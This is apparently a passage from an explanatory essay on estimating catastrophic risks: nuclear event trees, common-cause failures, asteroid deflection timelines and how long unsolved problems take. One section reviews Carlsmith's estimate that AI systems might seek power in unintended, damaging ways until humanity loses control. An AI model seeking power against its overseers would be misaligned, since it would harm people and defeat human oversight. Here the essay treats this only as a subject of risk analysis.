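Generator B, like generator A, fails in 5% of all tests. The tree uses 10% for B because B is needed only when A has failed, and whatever stopped A, such as dirty fuel or a flood, may also have stopped B. An analyst who used 5% would underestimate the chance of core damage by half.

If this plant loses outside power once every 50 years, it should suffer core damage by this route about once every 50,000 years. A full study has an event tree for each kind of starting event and adds up the frequencies of all the branches that end in damage.

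### Scoring near misses

Nobody can check a figure of once in 50,000 years against the plant's own accident record. Near misses are much more common, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a programme for learning from them. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the programme began in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident.

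The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the method. Analysts enter the failures that occurred into a risk model of the plant and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. Suppose the invented plant loses outside power, generator A fails and generator B works. B had a 10% chance of failing, and the operators would then have had a 20% chance of being too late, so the event scores 10% × 20% = 2% even though nothing was damaged.

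Inspectors sometimes find a fault before the equipment is needed. They might find, for example, that a generator could not have started at any time in the past three months. Analysts then calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage over those months.

An event generally counts as an accident precursor if it scores at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor at one in a thousand. These are some of the significant ones:

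| Plant and year | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Browns Ferry 1, 1975 | An engineer looking for air leaks with a candle started a fire, and the reactor lost all its emergency core cooling systems | 40% |
| Rancho Seco, 1978 | Faulty instruments showed enough water in a steam generator, so operators were slow to add more and it dried out | 30% |
| Kewaunee, 1975 | Resin beads clogged the strainers of the emergency water pumps | 3% |
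| Davis-Besse, 2002 | Inspectors found several faults, including damage to the lid of the reactor vessel | 0.6% |
| Turkey Point 4, 1973 | Three emergency water pumps did not start automatically because nobody had installed the fuses | 0.1% |

The number of near misses is not very informative without their risk scores. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) covers 165 event reports from that year, from which analysts identified nine precursors. Inspectors identified one more. Over the ten years to 2024 there were 74 precursors, and two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk.

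However, adding up the scores does not give the expected number of accidents. Each loss of power at the invented plant has a 0.1% chance of ending in core damage, but if analysts scored every loss that stopped short of damage, the scores would average about 0.27%. The average is higher because analysts would count the same possible accident when both generators are available, again when one fails, and again when both fail. The scores are more useful for ranking events and for watching whether the risk is rising.

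These estimates are also only as good as the model behind them. At Browns Ferry, a fire started by one candle disabled the emergency cooling systems together. An analyst who had treated those systems as independent would have multiplied several small probabilities and concluded that losing all of them was close to impossible.

### One cause, several failures

The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, defines common-cause failures as multiple failures of components from shared root causes. When analysts know of a connection, such as two pumps sharing a power supply, they can model it explicitly. They use a separate common-cause term for connections they suspect but have not modeled explicitly.

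If three barriers each fail 10% of the time, and their failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1% of the time (10% × 10% × 10%).

Now let a tenth of each barrier's failures come from one cause that defeats all three. That cause occurs 1% of the time. The other 99% of the time, each barrier has a separate 9.1% chance of failing, which keeps its total at 10%. The chance that all three fail is

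0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091³ = 0.0107, or about 1.1%

This is nearly eleven times the independent figure, although no single barrier has become less reliable.

An event tree would give the same answer with the right conditional probabilities. The first barrier has a 10% chance of failing. If it fails, the second has an 18% chance of failing. If both fail, the last has a 59% chance of failing, because the shared cause is then the most likely explanation for the first two failures.

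The shared cause also changes which improvements are worth paying for:

| | Independent barriers | A tenth of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| Three barriers | 0.10% | 1.07% |
| Halve one barrier's separate failures | 0.05% | 1.04% |
| Add a fourth barrier of the same kind | 0.01% | 1.01% |
| Make the shared cause half as common | does not apply | 0.57% |

Halving one factor still halves the chance that every safeguard fails, but only if the factors are conditional probabilities, meaning each safeguard's chance of failing given that the earlier ones have failed. An engineer who makes one barrier more reliable in ordinary tests may do almost nothing about a cause that would defeat it along with the others.

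The tenth was an assumption, but researchers can measure the share for nuclear plants. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, divide the number of failure events that disable exactly two components by the number of all failure events in the group. For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, the figure is about 1.1% overall, 3.5% among failures with an environmental cause, such as heat, smoke or debris, and 1.9% among those caused by human error.

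Common-cause failures at US plants fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about 3 a year in 2017–2020. Ma and colleagues point out that the shares are harder to estimate with fewer failures to count.

No such database exists for global catastrophes, so analysts have to look for shared causes of failure by thinking through the response. A missed warning about an asteroid would rule out deflection and leave no time to evacuate people or store food. Panic could block the roads that both evacuees and rescue workers need, and hoarding could defeat a rationing plan. If a pandemic stopped factories and ports, hospitals could run short of protective equipment at the same time as vaccine makers ran short of ingredients. In NASA's 2024 exercise, a single budget dispute in Congress could have delayed both the spacecraft to inspect the asteroid and the one to deflect it.

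Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call conditions that weaken many defences "risk factors". A regional war may never threaten extinction itself, but it can stop governments from cooperating against something that does. In their aviation example, a terrorist attack at one airport diverted planes to another. Because of the congestion there, planes had to taxi on the runway used for take-off, and two collided in the deadliest accident in aviation history. They also warn planners against keeping the instructions for a power cut on a computer.

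### Too many steps

Splitting an unprecedented disaster into steps can keep people from overestimating its likelihood, since a detailed story may sound convincing even when each part of it is doubtful. If the disaster requires ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the chance that all ten happen is only about 11%.

But the product can easily come out too low. People often judge each step in isolation, even though the earlier steps, if they happened, would be strong evidence for the later ones. Someone who gave each of the three barriers with a shared cause a 10% chance of failing would make this mistake and get 0.1% instead of 1.1%. The mistake can occur more often when there are more steps.

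A calculation can also leave out alternative routes to failure. For the invented asteroid, the response fails if either the launch is late or the mission fails, which is why the chance of failure was 40%. Someone who told the story as "the launch is late and then the mission fails" might instead multiply 20% by 25% and get 5%.

An analyst can check for both problems by estimating the probability of the whole event directly and comparing it with the product. A large gap is a reason to recheck the steps, though it doesn't show which figure is wrong.

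### Carlsmith's estimate for power-seeking AI

A well-known estimate of this kind comes from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he first circulated in 2021, he considered whether AI systems that seek power in ways their makers did not intend would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He split the question into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that the ones before it were true:

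| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes feasible to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand their strategic position | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look useful | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended and highly damaging ways | 65% | 14% |
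| This grows until humanity has lost nearly all its power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He rounded the result to 5% and later raised it to about 10%. The essay *'Dissolving' AI Risk* reports that a search found no published account of which steps had changed. Modest changes would have been enough, since raising the fourth premise to 80% and the fifth to 60%, for instance, gives 9.5%.

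The grant-maker Open Philanthropy asked other researchers to review the report and give their own probabilities. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, which turns Carlsmith's argument into an interactive model, puts the reviewers' median estimate at 9.15%. The estimates varied widely. A curve based on them implies that about one in ten such experts would put the risk above 17%, and one in twenty above 27%.

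Some reviewers were reluctant to accept the six-way split, so the model has no figure for them. Several also found the 2070 deadline awkward, according to *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. Both complaints affect how to interpret the 5%, which covers one route to catastrophe by one date. It leaves out later disasters and those in which people deliberately use AI to do harm, so quoting it as the total risk from AI would be a mistake.

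*'Dissolving' AI Risk* also reports a survey that allows a rough test for the multiple-stage error. In it, 42 people with an interest in AI risk estimated the probabilities in a similar chain of six steps, with no deadline and on the assumption that someone builds AI with general human-level abilities. Multiplying their average answers gives an 18.7% chance of catastrophe. When asked directly for the overall chance, the same people gave an average of 23.2%. Among the 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 29.6% and 39.1%.

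The products are lower in both groups, as expected from the multiple-stage error, but only by about a fifth to a quarter. Part of the gap may arise because multiplying the group's averages ignores that someone who is pessimistic about one step is often pessimistic about the rest. The author also reports that respondents understood some questions differently. On this evidence, splitting the question into steps cannot explain most of the disagreement between people who put the risk near zero and people who put it above a half.

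### Mean or median

The essay's main claim is that, because people are very unsure about each step, a low risk is more likely than multiplying a single estimate for each step would suggest.

The author picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated the process 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3%, and about one in twenty was 50% or more. A single low answer makes the product small, and high answers for other steps cannot make up for it, because no step can be more than 100% likely. For example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% give 1.3%, and the product stays at 1.3% even if the sixth step is 100% likely.

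The products have a geometric mean of 1.6%, which is the essay's main estimate. The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product, and very small numbers pull it down sharply. The ordinary mean is much higher, close to the 15% estimated by the Future Fund, the charity running the essay contest. The fund had said that a figure as low as 3% would change its plans, so the choice of average could have changed how it spent its money.

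The ordinary mean is the right way to average estimates of the chance that a single event will happen. If there is a 50% chance that the risk is 0.1% and a 50% chance that it is 40%, the chance of catastrophe is 0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 40%, or about 20%. The geometric mean is only 2%, and an insurer who used it to set premiums would charge too little to cover its losses and soon go bankrupt.

The asteroid 2024 YR4 is an extreme case. When its chance of hitting Earth stood at 3.1%, each exact orbit that fitted the measurements had a risk of either zero or 100%. Most of these orbits missed Earth, so the median and geometric mean of the risks were both zero, but zero would have been the wrong estimate of the chance of impact.

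The essay borrows its method from Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), who studied why we see no alien civilisations. It illustrates their point with a coin toss that creates either ten billion civilisations or none. The mean is five billion, yet finding none would not be surprising. The mean number of civilisations doesn't give the chance that any exist, which is 50%, the mean of 0% and 100%. In the AI case, the simulated products are already probabilities, so their mean answers the question directly.

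A better argument for the lower figure is that the spread in a survey comes from people disagreeing. Some of them may be wrong, and a few very high answers can dominate an ordinary mean. But very low answers can dominate a geometric mean. If nine people say 20% and one says one in a million, the ordinary mean is 18%, the median is 20% and the geometric mean is 5.9%, so one overconfident optimist has cut the estimate by more than two thirds. The best average for combining opinions depends on how much each person knows, and the simulation can't show which one that is.

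The author recommends more research into whether the true risk is high or low, and does not claim that a low typical risk makes the danger negligible. This is good advice whichever average one prefers. In the example with risks of 0.1% and 40%, a funder who found out which was true could spend far more if it were 40%. The research could start with whether people could contain a misbehaving system, because the survey answers on that question best distinguished the high-risk simulations from the low-risk ones.

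## When the method is known: time available against time needed

In the event tree for the invented power plant, operators had a 20% chance of restoring power too late. In that case, they know what to do and do it correctly, but the core is damaged before they finish. A mission to deflect an asteroid can also be too late, even if every part of it works.

### The chance of being late

The time available runs from the first usable warning to the last moment at which a response can work. The time needed is how long people take to decide on a response, develop it and carry it out. A response fails in time if the second is longer than the first:

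P(too late) = P(time needed > time available)

Nobody knows either length in advance, so each needs a probability distribution. A common choice is the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the time follows a normal curve. It never goes below zero, and it has a long tail on the right, which suits projects that may finish a little early but can overrun by years. If the two times are independent, the chance of being late is

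P(too late) = 1 − Φ( ln(A/N) ÷ √(σ₁² + σ₂²) )

Here A and N are the medians of the time available and the time needed, σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the logarithms of those times, and Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z.

Suppose the median estimate is 10 years for the time governments have and 7 years for the time they need. If σ is 0.5 for both, there is a 90% chance that the time available is between 4.4 and 23 years, and a 90% chance that the time needed is between 3.1 and 16 years. Dividing ln(10/7), which is 0.357, by √(0.5² + 0.5²), which is 0.707, gives 0.504. The chance of being late is therefore 1 − Φ(0.504), or about 31%, even though the median time available is three years longer than the median time needed. If σ is 0.25 for both, the chance is about 16%.

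Because the formula uses the ratio of the medians, saving a year on the response lowers the chance of being late more here than gaining a year of warning does. With σ at 0.5, cutting the median time needed from 7 years to 5 lowers that chance from 31% to 16%. Earlier warning would have to add four years to achieve the same reduction.

Less uncertainty can raise the chance of being late. If governments had a median of 7 years and needed a median of 10, that chance would be 69% with σ at 0.5 and 84% with σ at 0.25, because they would be less likely to get enough extra time, or finish quickly enough, to make up the difference.

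### When one cause affects both times

A budget cut could close a survey telescope, so that warnings come later, and also break up the team that would build the spacecraft. Short warnings and slow responses would then tend to occur together. If ρ is the correlation between the logarithms of the two times, the square root in the formula becomes √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂). A negative ρ makes it larger:

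| Median available and needed | σ of each | Late if independent | Late if ρ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 7 years | 0.5 | 31% | 34% |
| 10 and 7 years | 0.25 | 16% | 21% |
| 20 and 7 years | 0.5 | 7% | 11% |
| 20 and 7 years | 0.25 | 0.15% | 0.8% |

The shared cause makes little difference in the first row, where the response is often late anyway, but it makes a late response five times as likely in the last row. An analyst who sees a comfortable margin therefore has the most reason to look for something that could both shorten the time available and lengthen the time needed. A positive correlation between the two times makes a late response less likely, and would arise if people worked faster whenever the warning was short.

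### Operators with a deadline

Nuclear regulators make the same comparison for reactor crews. NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (2022) is a method for estimating the chance that a crew fails at a task, such as starting emergency cooling. A crew can fail by making a mistake or by running out of time:

P(failure) = 1 − (1 − Pc) × (1 − Pt)

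Pc is the chance that the crew makes a mistake when it has enough time, and Pt is the chance that the crew needs more time than it has. The analyst estimates Pt assuming that the crew works at its normal pace. If a deadline makes mistakes more likely, the analyst counts that in Pc.

The time required is counted until the plant reaches the condition that counts as success. Cooling the reactor and lowering its pressure, for example, usually takes much longer than working the controls.

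The NRC recommends a lognormal distribution for the time required because it best fit the records of how long crews took. Most crews finished near the median, and a few took much longer. For tasks in the control room, σ was 0.28. The NRC warns that using this figure for work elsewhere in the plant may be too optimistic.

In its worked example, a crew needs a median of 20 minutes and has a median of 30. There is a 5% chance that the task takes more than 24 minutes, and a 5% chance that more than 35 minutes are available. The time required is lognormal throughout, but the NRC tries several assumptions about the time available:

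| Time available | Chance of being late |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 30 minutes | 0.013% |
| Lognormal | 0.29% |
| Normal | 0.59% |
| Weibull | 2.5% |

The Weibull, another common distribution for durations, has the same median and 95th percentile here as the lognormal, but it gives more weight to the very short times that make a crew late. Fixing the time available at its median makes the risk look less than a twentieth of the lognormal figure. Jefferson, Coles and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability*, likewise warn that a single figure can hide the risk from differences between crews and conditions.

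The example also assumes that crews take very similar times. If only 5% take more than 24 minutes, σ is about 0.11. Using the 0.28 from real control-room tasks instead raises the lognormal result from 0.29% to about 8.5%, a bigger change than switching to the Weibull.

A crew that needs longer than expected for one task also has less time available for the next, so the NRC tells analysts to consider the whole sequence.

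Even for reactors, the estimates depend partly on judgement. *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application* (Coles, Baweja and Jefferson, 2024) describes a workshop at which six specialists discussed how to estimate the two times. Analysts of asteroid deflection have much less evidence, since no government has ever had to deflect an asteroid before a deadline. The σ for such a mission is probably well above 0.28, because governments would be doing most of the work for the first time, whereas reactor crews can practise in simulators.

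### Why an early push can be small

When a spacecraft hits an asteroid to deflect it, it changes the asteroid's speed only slightly, so the asteroid needs years to drift far enough from its old path to miss Earth. An analyst can add this drift time to the time needed or subtract it from the time available, but not both.

A push in the direction of travel moves the asteroid onto a larger orbit, which takes longer to complete. *Parameter-space study of kinetic-impactor mission design* (2017) explains that the asteroid gets ahead of its old schedule at first, but the longer orbit soon makes it late. It reaches the crossing point after Earth has moved on. A head-on collision with a spacecraft makes it arrive early instead.

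The size of the drift follows from three steps, for an asteroid on a nearly circular orbit of radius a and period P, moving at speed v:

1. The speed and distance from the Sun fix the size of the orbit. A small change in speed, Δv, changes the radius by Δa/a = 2 × Δv/v.
2. By Kepler's third law, the period is proportional to a^(3/2). The period therefore changes by ΔP/P = 1.5 × Δa/a = 3 × Δv/v.
3. In a time t the asteroid completes t/P orbits and falls behind by ΔP on each one. The distance it falls behind is v × ΔP × t/P.

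The formula in step 3 is the one that *Parameter-space study of kinetic-impactor mission design* uses for the drift. Substituting the result of step 2 gives

drift = 3 × Δv × t

A push made ten times as early can therefore be ten times as small.

NASA's DART spacecraft provides a realistic value for Δv. It hit Dimorphos, which orbits a larger asteroid, Didymos. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater* (2026) reports that Dimorphos originally took 11 hours 55 minutes to complete an orbit and that the impact changed this by 33 minutes, or 4.6%. By step 2, its speed changed by a third of that percentage, about 1.5%. Dimorphos orbits at roughly 17 cm per second, so the change was about 2.6 mm per second.

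If an asteroid orbiting the Sun received the same push, the time it would take to drift by one Earth radius, 6,371 km, would be

6,371 km ÷ (3 × 2.6 mm/s) ≈ 820 million seconds, or 26 years

With less time, the push has to be larger:

| Time left to drift | Change in speed needed | Multiple of DART's push |
|---|---|---|
| 26 years | 2.6 mm/s | 1 |
| 10 years | 6.7 mm/s | 2.6 |
| 5 years | 13 mm/s | 5.2 |
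| 2 years | 34 mm/s | 13 |

The formula does not work when there is too little time for the asteroid to complete many orbits. *Optimal impact strategies for asteroid deflection* (2011) finds that the push must then be larger, and that its best direction depends on the orbit and the time left.

The 26-year estimate also leaves out several factors that affect how long a real mission needs. Earth's gravity pulls an approaching asteroid inwards, so the asteroid has to drift by more than one Earth radius. At an approach speed of 10 km per second, it has to drift about 1.5 radii, which takes 39 years. Only drift across the line of approach helps, and drift along the orbit is usually partly parallel to that line. However, an asteroid that would only just clip Earth needs less drift than one heading for the centre.

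The factor of three applies to nearly circular orbits. On an elongated orbit, a push deflects an asteroid most at perihelion, the point closest to the Sun, according to research summarised in *Shallow Encounters' Impact on Asteroid Deflection Prediction and Implications on Trajectory Design* (2023). But a spacecraft may need a much faster launch to reach the asteroid there, and *Optimal impact strategies for asteroid deflection* finds that perihelion is not always the best place to hit it when the calculation includes the spacecraft's flight.

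Size makes the biggest difference. Dimorphos is 151 metres across. An asteroid twice as wide would have about eight times the mass, so the same spacecraft would change its speed by an eighth as much, and the drift would take more than 200 years.

### What DART and Hera measured

When a spacecraft hits an asteroid, it throws debris backwards out of the crater, and the recoil adds to the push. Engineers describe this with a number called β, the momentum the asteroid gains divided by the momentum the spacecraft brings:

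Δv = β × spacecraft mass × impact speed ÷ asteroid mass

If the debris adds no momentum, β is 1 and the asteroid takes 25 years to drift far enough, compared with 10 years if β is 2.5. An analyst who doesn't know β therefore doesn't know how much of the warning time the drift will take.

DART showed that a spacecraft can hit a small asteroid and shift it, which removed most of the doubt about whether the method works. But IT-Online's *Hera reveals stadium-sized crater from controlled asteroid impact* (2026) describes the 33-minute change as much greater than predicted. Engineers could not forecast the result, and although the error was in the helpful direction this time, the next asteroid may respond less.

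ESA launched the Hera spacecraft in October 2024 to find out what DART had done. Hera photographed Dimorphos on 3 November 2026, and its team presented the first findings on 25 November. DART had flattened one face of Dimorphos into a crater as wide as the asteroid. The boulder fields elsewhere looked as they had in 2022. Dimorphos was tumbling, and hundreds of boulders a few metres across were orbiting Dimorphos and its larger companion, Didymos.

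Hera's team has to allow for the boulders as the spacecraft moves closer. If a real deflection used several impactors in a row, the later ones might have to fly through debris from the first.

Hera is due to measure the mass of Dimorphos during its stay, the most important measurement for β. Telescopes have measured how much the orbit changed, but scientists also need the mass to calculate how much momentum Dimorphos gained. The result should narrow the range of pushes that engineers expect on other asteroids, though scientists cannot learn from one asteroid how much β varies between them. Neither DART nor Hera reduces the uncertainty about how long governments will take to decide, or how long engineers will take to build a spacecraft.

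### Lead times that start at launch

Published estimates of the time needed often leave those two steps out. *The Deflector Selector* (2018), which compares deflection technologies, subtracts the spacecraft's travel time from the time between an asteroid's discovery and its impact, and checks whether enough is left for the deflection. It assumes that people launch the spacecraft as soon as they discover the asteroid.

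*Assembled Kinetic Impactor for Deflecting Asteroids* (2020) also counts time from launch. It simulates missions that leave Earth 10 or 25 years before impact, and compares a conventional spacecraft with a heavier one that stays attached to the last stage of its rocket. Without any added push from debris, one heavy impactor launched 10 years ahead moved the target 399 km, compared with 225 km for a conventional one launched 25 years ahead, so the extra mass more than made up for launching 15 years later.

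A single spacecraft of either type was still far from enough. Even with β at 2.5, moving the asteroid 1.4 Earth radii with a 10-year lead took 9 heavy impactors of about 8.7 tonnes each (79 tonnes in total) or 32 conventional ones of about 5.1 tonnes each (163 tonnes in total). The heavy impactors hit the asteroid 7.8 years before it was due at Earth and the conventional ones 8.9 years before, so the flights took only one or two years and the asteroid had most of the decade to drift off its original path.

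### Short and long warnings

Large asteroids are easier to see, so surveys tend to find them earlier. But the warning also depends on the orbit and on luck, and no fixed number of years goes with each size. Four cases show the range:

| Asteroid | Width | Time from discovery or warning to possible impact |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, 2022 exercise | Small | 6 months |
| 2024 YR4 | About 60 m | 8 years |
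| Invented, 2024 exercise | Most likely 100–320 m | 14 years |
| Apophis | About 340 m | 24 years |

SpaceNews reports that the asteroid in the 2022 exercise hit North Carolina. Six months of warning is too little time to build a spacecraft, fly it to an asteroid and wait for the asteroid to drift off its collision course, but it may be plenty of time to evacuate a region and save most of the people in danger. An analyst therefore has to compare the time available with the time needed separately for each response.

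Fourteen years sounds ample, but the steps before the drift use it up quickly. In the 2024 exercise, telescopes could not observe the asteroid again for seven months. Suppose that governments then took 18 months to agree on a mission and pay for it, and that building and flying each spacecraft took five years (both invented figures). They could send a spacecraft to inspect the asteroid before building one to deflect it, or they could build both at once:

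| | Inspect first | Build both at once |
|---|---|---|
| Time left to drift | 2.2 years | 7.2 years |
| Change in speed needed | 31 mm/s | 9.3 mm/s |
| DART-sized impacts if it is 100 m across | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DART-sized impacts if it is 151 m across | 12 | 3.6 |
| DART-sized impacts if it is 320 m across | 110 | 34 |

These figures use the one-radius target and assume that the asteroid responds as Dimorphos did. Inspecting first more than triples the number of impacts needed. Building both missions at once means paying for the deflection mission while there is still a 28% chance that the asteroid will miss, and choosing the number of spacecraft before anyone knows the asteroid's mass. Leaders at the exercise doubted that Congress would act early, so the slower plan is closer to what they expected.

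For a 151-metre asteroid, four impacts would shorten the drift to about 6.5 years and bring the total time needed to 13.6 years, only eight months less than the 14.3 available. If σ for the time needed is 0.25, the chance of being late is about 42%. Eight impacts would cut that chance to about 10%.

### Finding the asteroid sooner

After the 2024 exercise, Lindley Johnson of NASA said that the "largest gap" was not knowing the whole population of asteroids, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Tabletop Exercise Illuminates Gaps in Responding to Theoretical Asteroid Threats* (2024). NASA is building a space telescope, NEO Surveyor, to help fill that gap. It will detect asteroids by their infrared light and can search toward the Sun, where ground-based telescopes have more difficulty.

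At the time of the exercise report, NASA proposed launching NEO Surveyor in June 2028. In May 2026, NASA (2026) said that the launch would be no earlier than September 2027. That date could still slip, but NASA's *NEO Surveyor's Sunshade Gets Inspected* (2026) reports that one large component, the sunshade, which also carries the solar cells, arrived early, in May.

The telescope would still come too late for some asteroids. Suppose it launches on the earliest date and finds one on a collision course a year later, in September 2028. If agreeing on a mission takes 18 months and building and flying the spacecraft takes five years, the spacecraft arrives in the spring of 2035. It could not deflect an asteroid due to hit before then, and one due soon afterwards would need a very large push.

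For later impacts, earlier discovery could help more than a faster response. In an invented example, suppose an asteroid is going to hit and a response takes a median of 10 years. Today's telescopes have a 50% chance of finding the asteroid early, with a median warning of 40 years, and a 50% chance of finding it late, with a median warning of 4 years. If σ is 0.5 throughout, the response is late 2.5% of the time after an early discovery and 90% of the time after a late one, or 46% overall.

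Halving the time needed to five years would reduce the 46% to 31%, while raising the chance of early discovery to 90% would reduce it to 11%. Faster engineering helps less because even a five-year response is usually too slow for an asteroid discovered four years before impact.

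## When no method is known: how long solutions take

Engineers can estimate how long a deflection mission would take because they have built similar spacecraft before. Nobody can do the same for a vaccine against a virus when every attempt to make one has failed, because the time needed includes finding a method, and there may not be one.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who co-wrote the paper on three layers of defence, discussed such problems in a 2014 essay, *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. Giving every child a laptop would be hard, but someone could estimate the cost fairly well. People may not know the cost of developing an economical fusion reactor even to the nearest factor of ten. Splitting the problem into parts doesn't help much, because one part may contain nearly all the difficulty, and a team that has finished nine parts out of ten could still have most of the work left.

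When no method is known, an analyst can look at how long people took to solve other problems. Records exist for mathematical conjectures, vaccines and large projects, and the times differ greatly between these groups.

### Mathematical conjectures

A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians suspect is true but have not proved. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (2020) is by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. It uses a list of conjectures that the group took from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated in 2020. For each conjecture, the group recorded when it was proposed and when, if ever, it was settled.

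Many of the conjectures were still open, so the group used the Kaplan–Meier estimator instead of averaging the solution times. The estimator calculates the share of conjectures open at each age that stay open to the next, and multiplies those shares together. A conjecture from 1990 that was still open in 2020 counts for its first thirty years and then drops out of the calculation. The resulting curve closely fits an exponential with a half-life of 117 years. At that rate, an open conjecture has about a 6% chance of being solved in the next ten years and a 26% chance in the next fifty.

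Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, studied 144 conjectures, 60 solved and 84 open. They settled on a solution rate of 1% a year, which means a half-life of 69 years and an average wait of 100 years.

A forecast in New Scientist gave a roughly 50% chance that someone would settle the P versus NP problem by 2024. The problem asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. The forecasters used 18 famous solved problems, and leaving out unsolved ones can badly bias an estimate. Suppose mathematicians posed 100 problems fifty years ago, and each has had a 1% chance of being solved every year. By now they would have solved about 39, after an average of 23 years. An analyst who looked only at those 39 would think that such problems take 23 years on average, when the true average is 100.

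Hisano and Sornette included open problems and put the chance that P versus NP would be solved by 2024 at 41%. They mention allowing for growth in the number of mathematicians, but a constant rate of 1% a year also gives 41% over the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem, to 2024. By the time they wrote, 41 of those years had passed without a proof. With a constant rate, the chance of a solution in a given year doesn't depend on how many years have already passed, so the chance for the remaining twelve was about 11%. Nobody had solved the problem by the end of 2024, which fits the lower figure better but is weak evidence on its own.

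The lists have other biases. Bergal, the corresponding author for AI Impacts, notes that solution times may look too short because people forget old unsolved conjectures, or too long because especially hard conjectures become famous. Hisano and Sornette think that many conjectures solved within a few decades are missing. Even among famous solved conjectures, the times vary widely. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists 8 years for the Adams conjecture and 78 for the Heawood conjecture.

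The historical rate may also be out of date. Jin, Ke and Sui (2026), in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, examined 32,944 mathematics preprints from March to August 2026. In those where AI made a substantive contribution, they found 717 records of named open problems, 510 of them (71%) fully resolved according to the preprints. That percentage is not the success rate of mathematicians who use AI, because Jin and colleagues did not check the proofs and people are more likely to write a paper when they succeed. Most of the problems with a reported date were from 2000 or later, so they may be easier than the old conjectures on Wikipedia.

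Sempere (2023) suggests a fairer test, which is to take an old list of unsolved problems and count how many have since been solved. *Math conjectures and their probabilities of survival* (2022) provides such a list, fixed in November 2022, with forecasts for 2027 and 2032. If the half-life is still 117 years, mathematicians should solve only about 3% of the list in the first five years. A much larger share would be good evidence that the pace has increased.

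### Vaccines

Mao, Zimmerman and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing research and development, launch, and scale up timelines of 18 vaccines*, compared ten COVID-19 vaccines with eight others. They measured development time from the first idea to the first approval in a low- or middle-income country. The median was 0.9 years for the COVID-19 vaccines and 14.2 years for the others, which ranged from 4 to 34 years.

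Moderna's vaccine received US authorisation 352 days after the disease emerged, according to *COVID-19 Vaccine Development and Rollout in Historical Perspective* (Glassman, Kenny and Yang, 2022). The previous modern record was four years, for mumps. But the 352 days exclude decades of earlier research on coronaviruses, including work that used the same mRNA technology against a related virus, MERS. Developers also ran key trial phases in parallel, and the US government spent an estimated $18 billion to $23 billion. Anyone who expects the next vaccine to take a year is assuming similar groundwork and funding.

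HIV is at the other extreme. In April 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years (History of Vaccines). IAVI, a non-profit vaccine developer, reported in 2025 that there was still no licensed HIV vaccine (IAVI, 2025). In January 2026 it announced a new Phase 1 trial, the earliest stage of testing in people (IAVI, 2026).

All 18 vaccines in the sample had won approval, so it could not have included one for HIV. Mao and colleagues also picked the eight older vaccines by hand, and they advise caution in interpreting the results. Their median shows how long successful development took, but not how likely development is to succeed.

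By 1984, scientists had produced vaccines against smallpox, polio and measles, but these successes were evidence about a different kind of virus from HIV. Nearly all early vaccines used weakened or killed versions of the pathogen, and Glassman and colleagues note that this approach has so far failed against HIV.

A similar difficulty arises within any reference class, because people tend to solve the easier problems first. Suppose half the problems in a field have a half-life of 10 years and the other half have a half-life of 100 years, and nobody can tell which are which. A new problem has a 28% chance of being solved within ten years. If it is still open after thirty years, it is probably one of the hard ones, and its chance of being solved in the next ten years is 12%.

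However, a problem can remain open because interest fades rather than because it is hard. Interest in vaccines for SARS and MERS faded when the outbreaks ended, according to *A Snapshot of the Global Race for Vaccines Targeting SARS-CoV-2*, and neither disease had an approved vaccine by 2020. Problems can also be solved after a long period of failure. In 2015, *Can immunological principles and cross-disciplinary science illuminate the path to vaccines* listed malaria as a disease without a vaccine, more than a century after scientists had identified its cause. The World Health Organization recommended a malaria vaccine in 2021.

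People may also avert much of the harm without finding the solution they were looking for. Antiretroviral drugs and preventive medicines have slowed the HIV epidemic, as Think Global Health's *NIH Budget Cuts Threaten HIV Research* describes, although there is still no vaccine. An estimate of the time needed should therefore count any response that works well enough.

### Large projects

Bent Flyvbjerg studies why large projects run late. According to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, his database covers more than 16,000 projects in 136 countries, from Olympic Games to nuclear power plants, and 91.5% of them went over budget, over schedule or both. Thought Economics quotes him as saying that only 0.5% met their budget and schedule and delivered the promised benefits.

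Flyvbjerg wrote in an article for the Cato Institute that about one in ten megaprojects, the largest kind of project, finishes on schedule, one in ten is on budget and one in ten delivers its benefits. He multiplied the three rates to get one success in a thousand. That assumes the three are independent, and the database suggests they are not. If they were, about 1% of projects would meet both budget and schedule, but 8.5% do. The database covers more than megaprojects, so the comparison is inexact, but the gap is large, and one problem, such as a bad design, can easily cause both a delay and an overspend.

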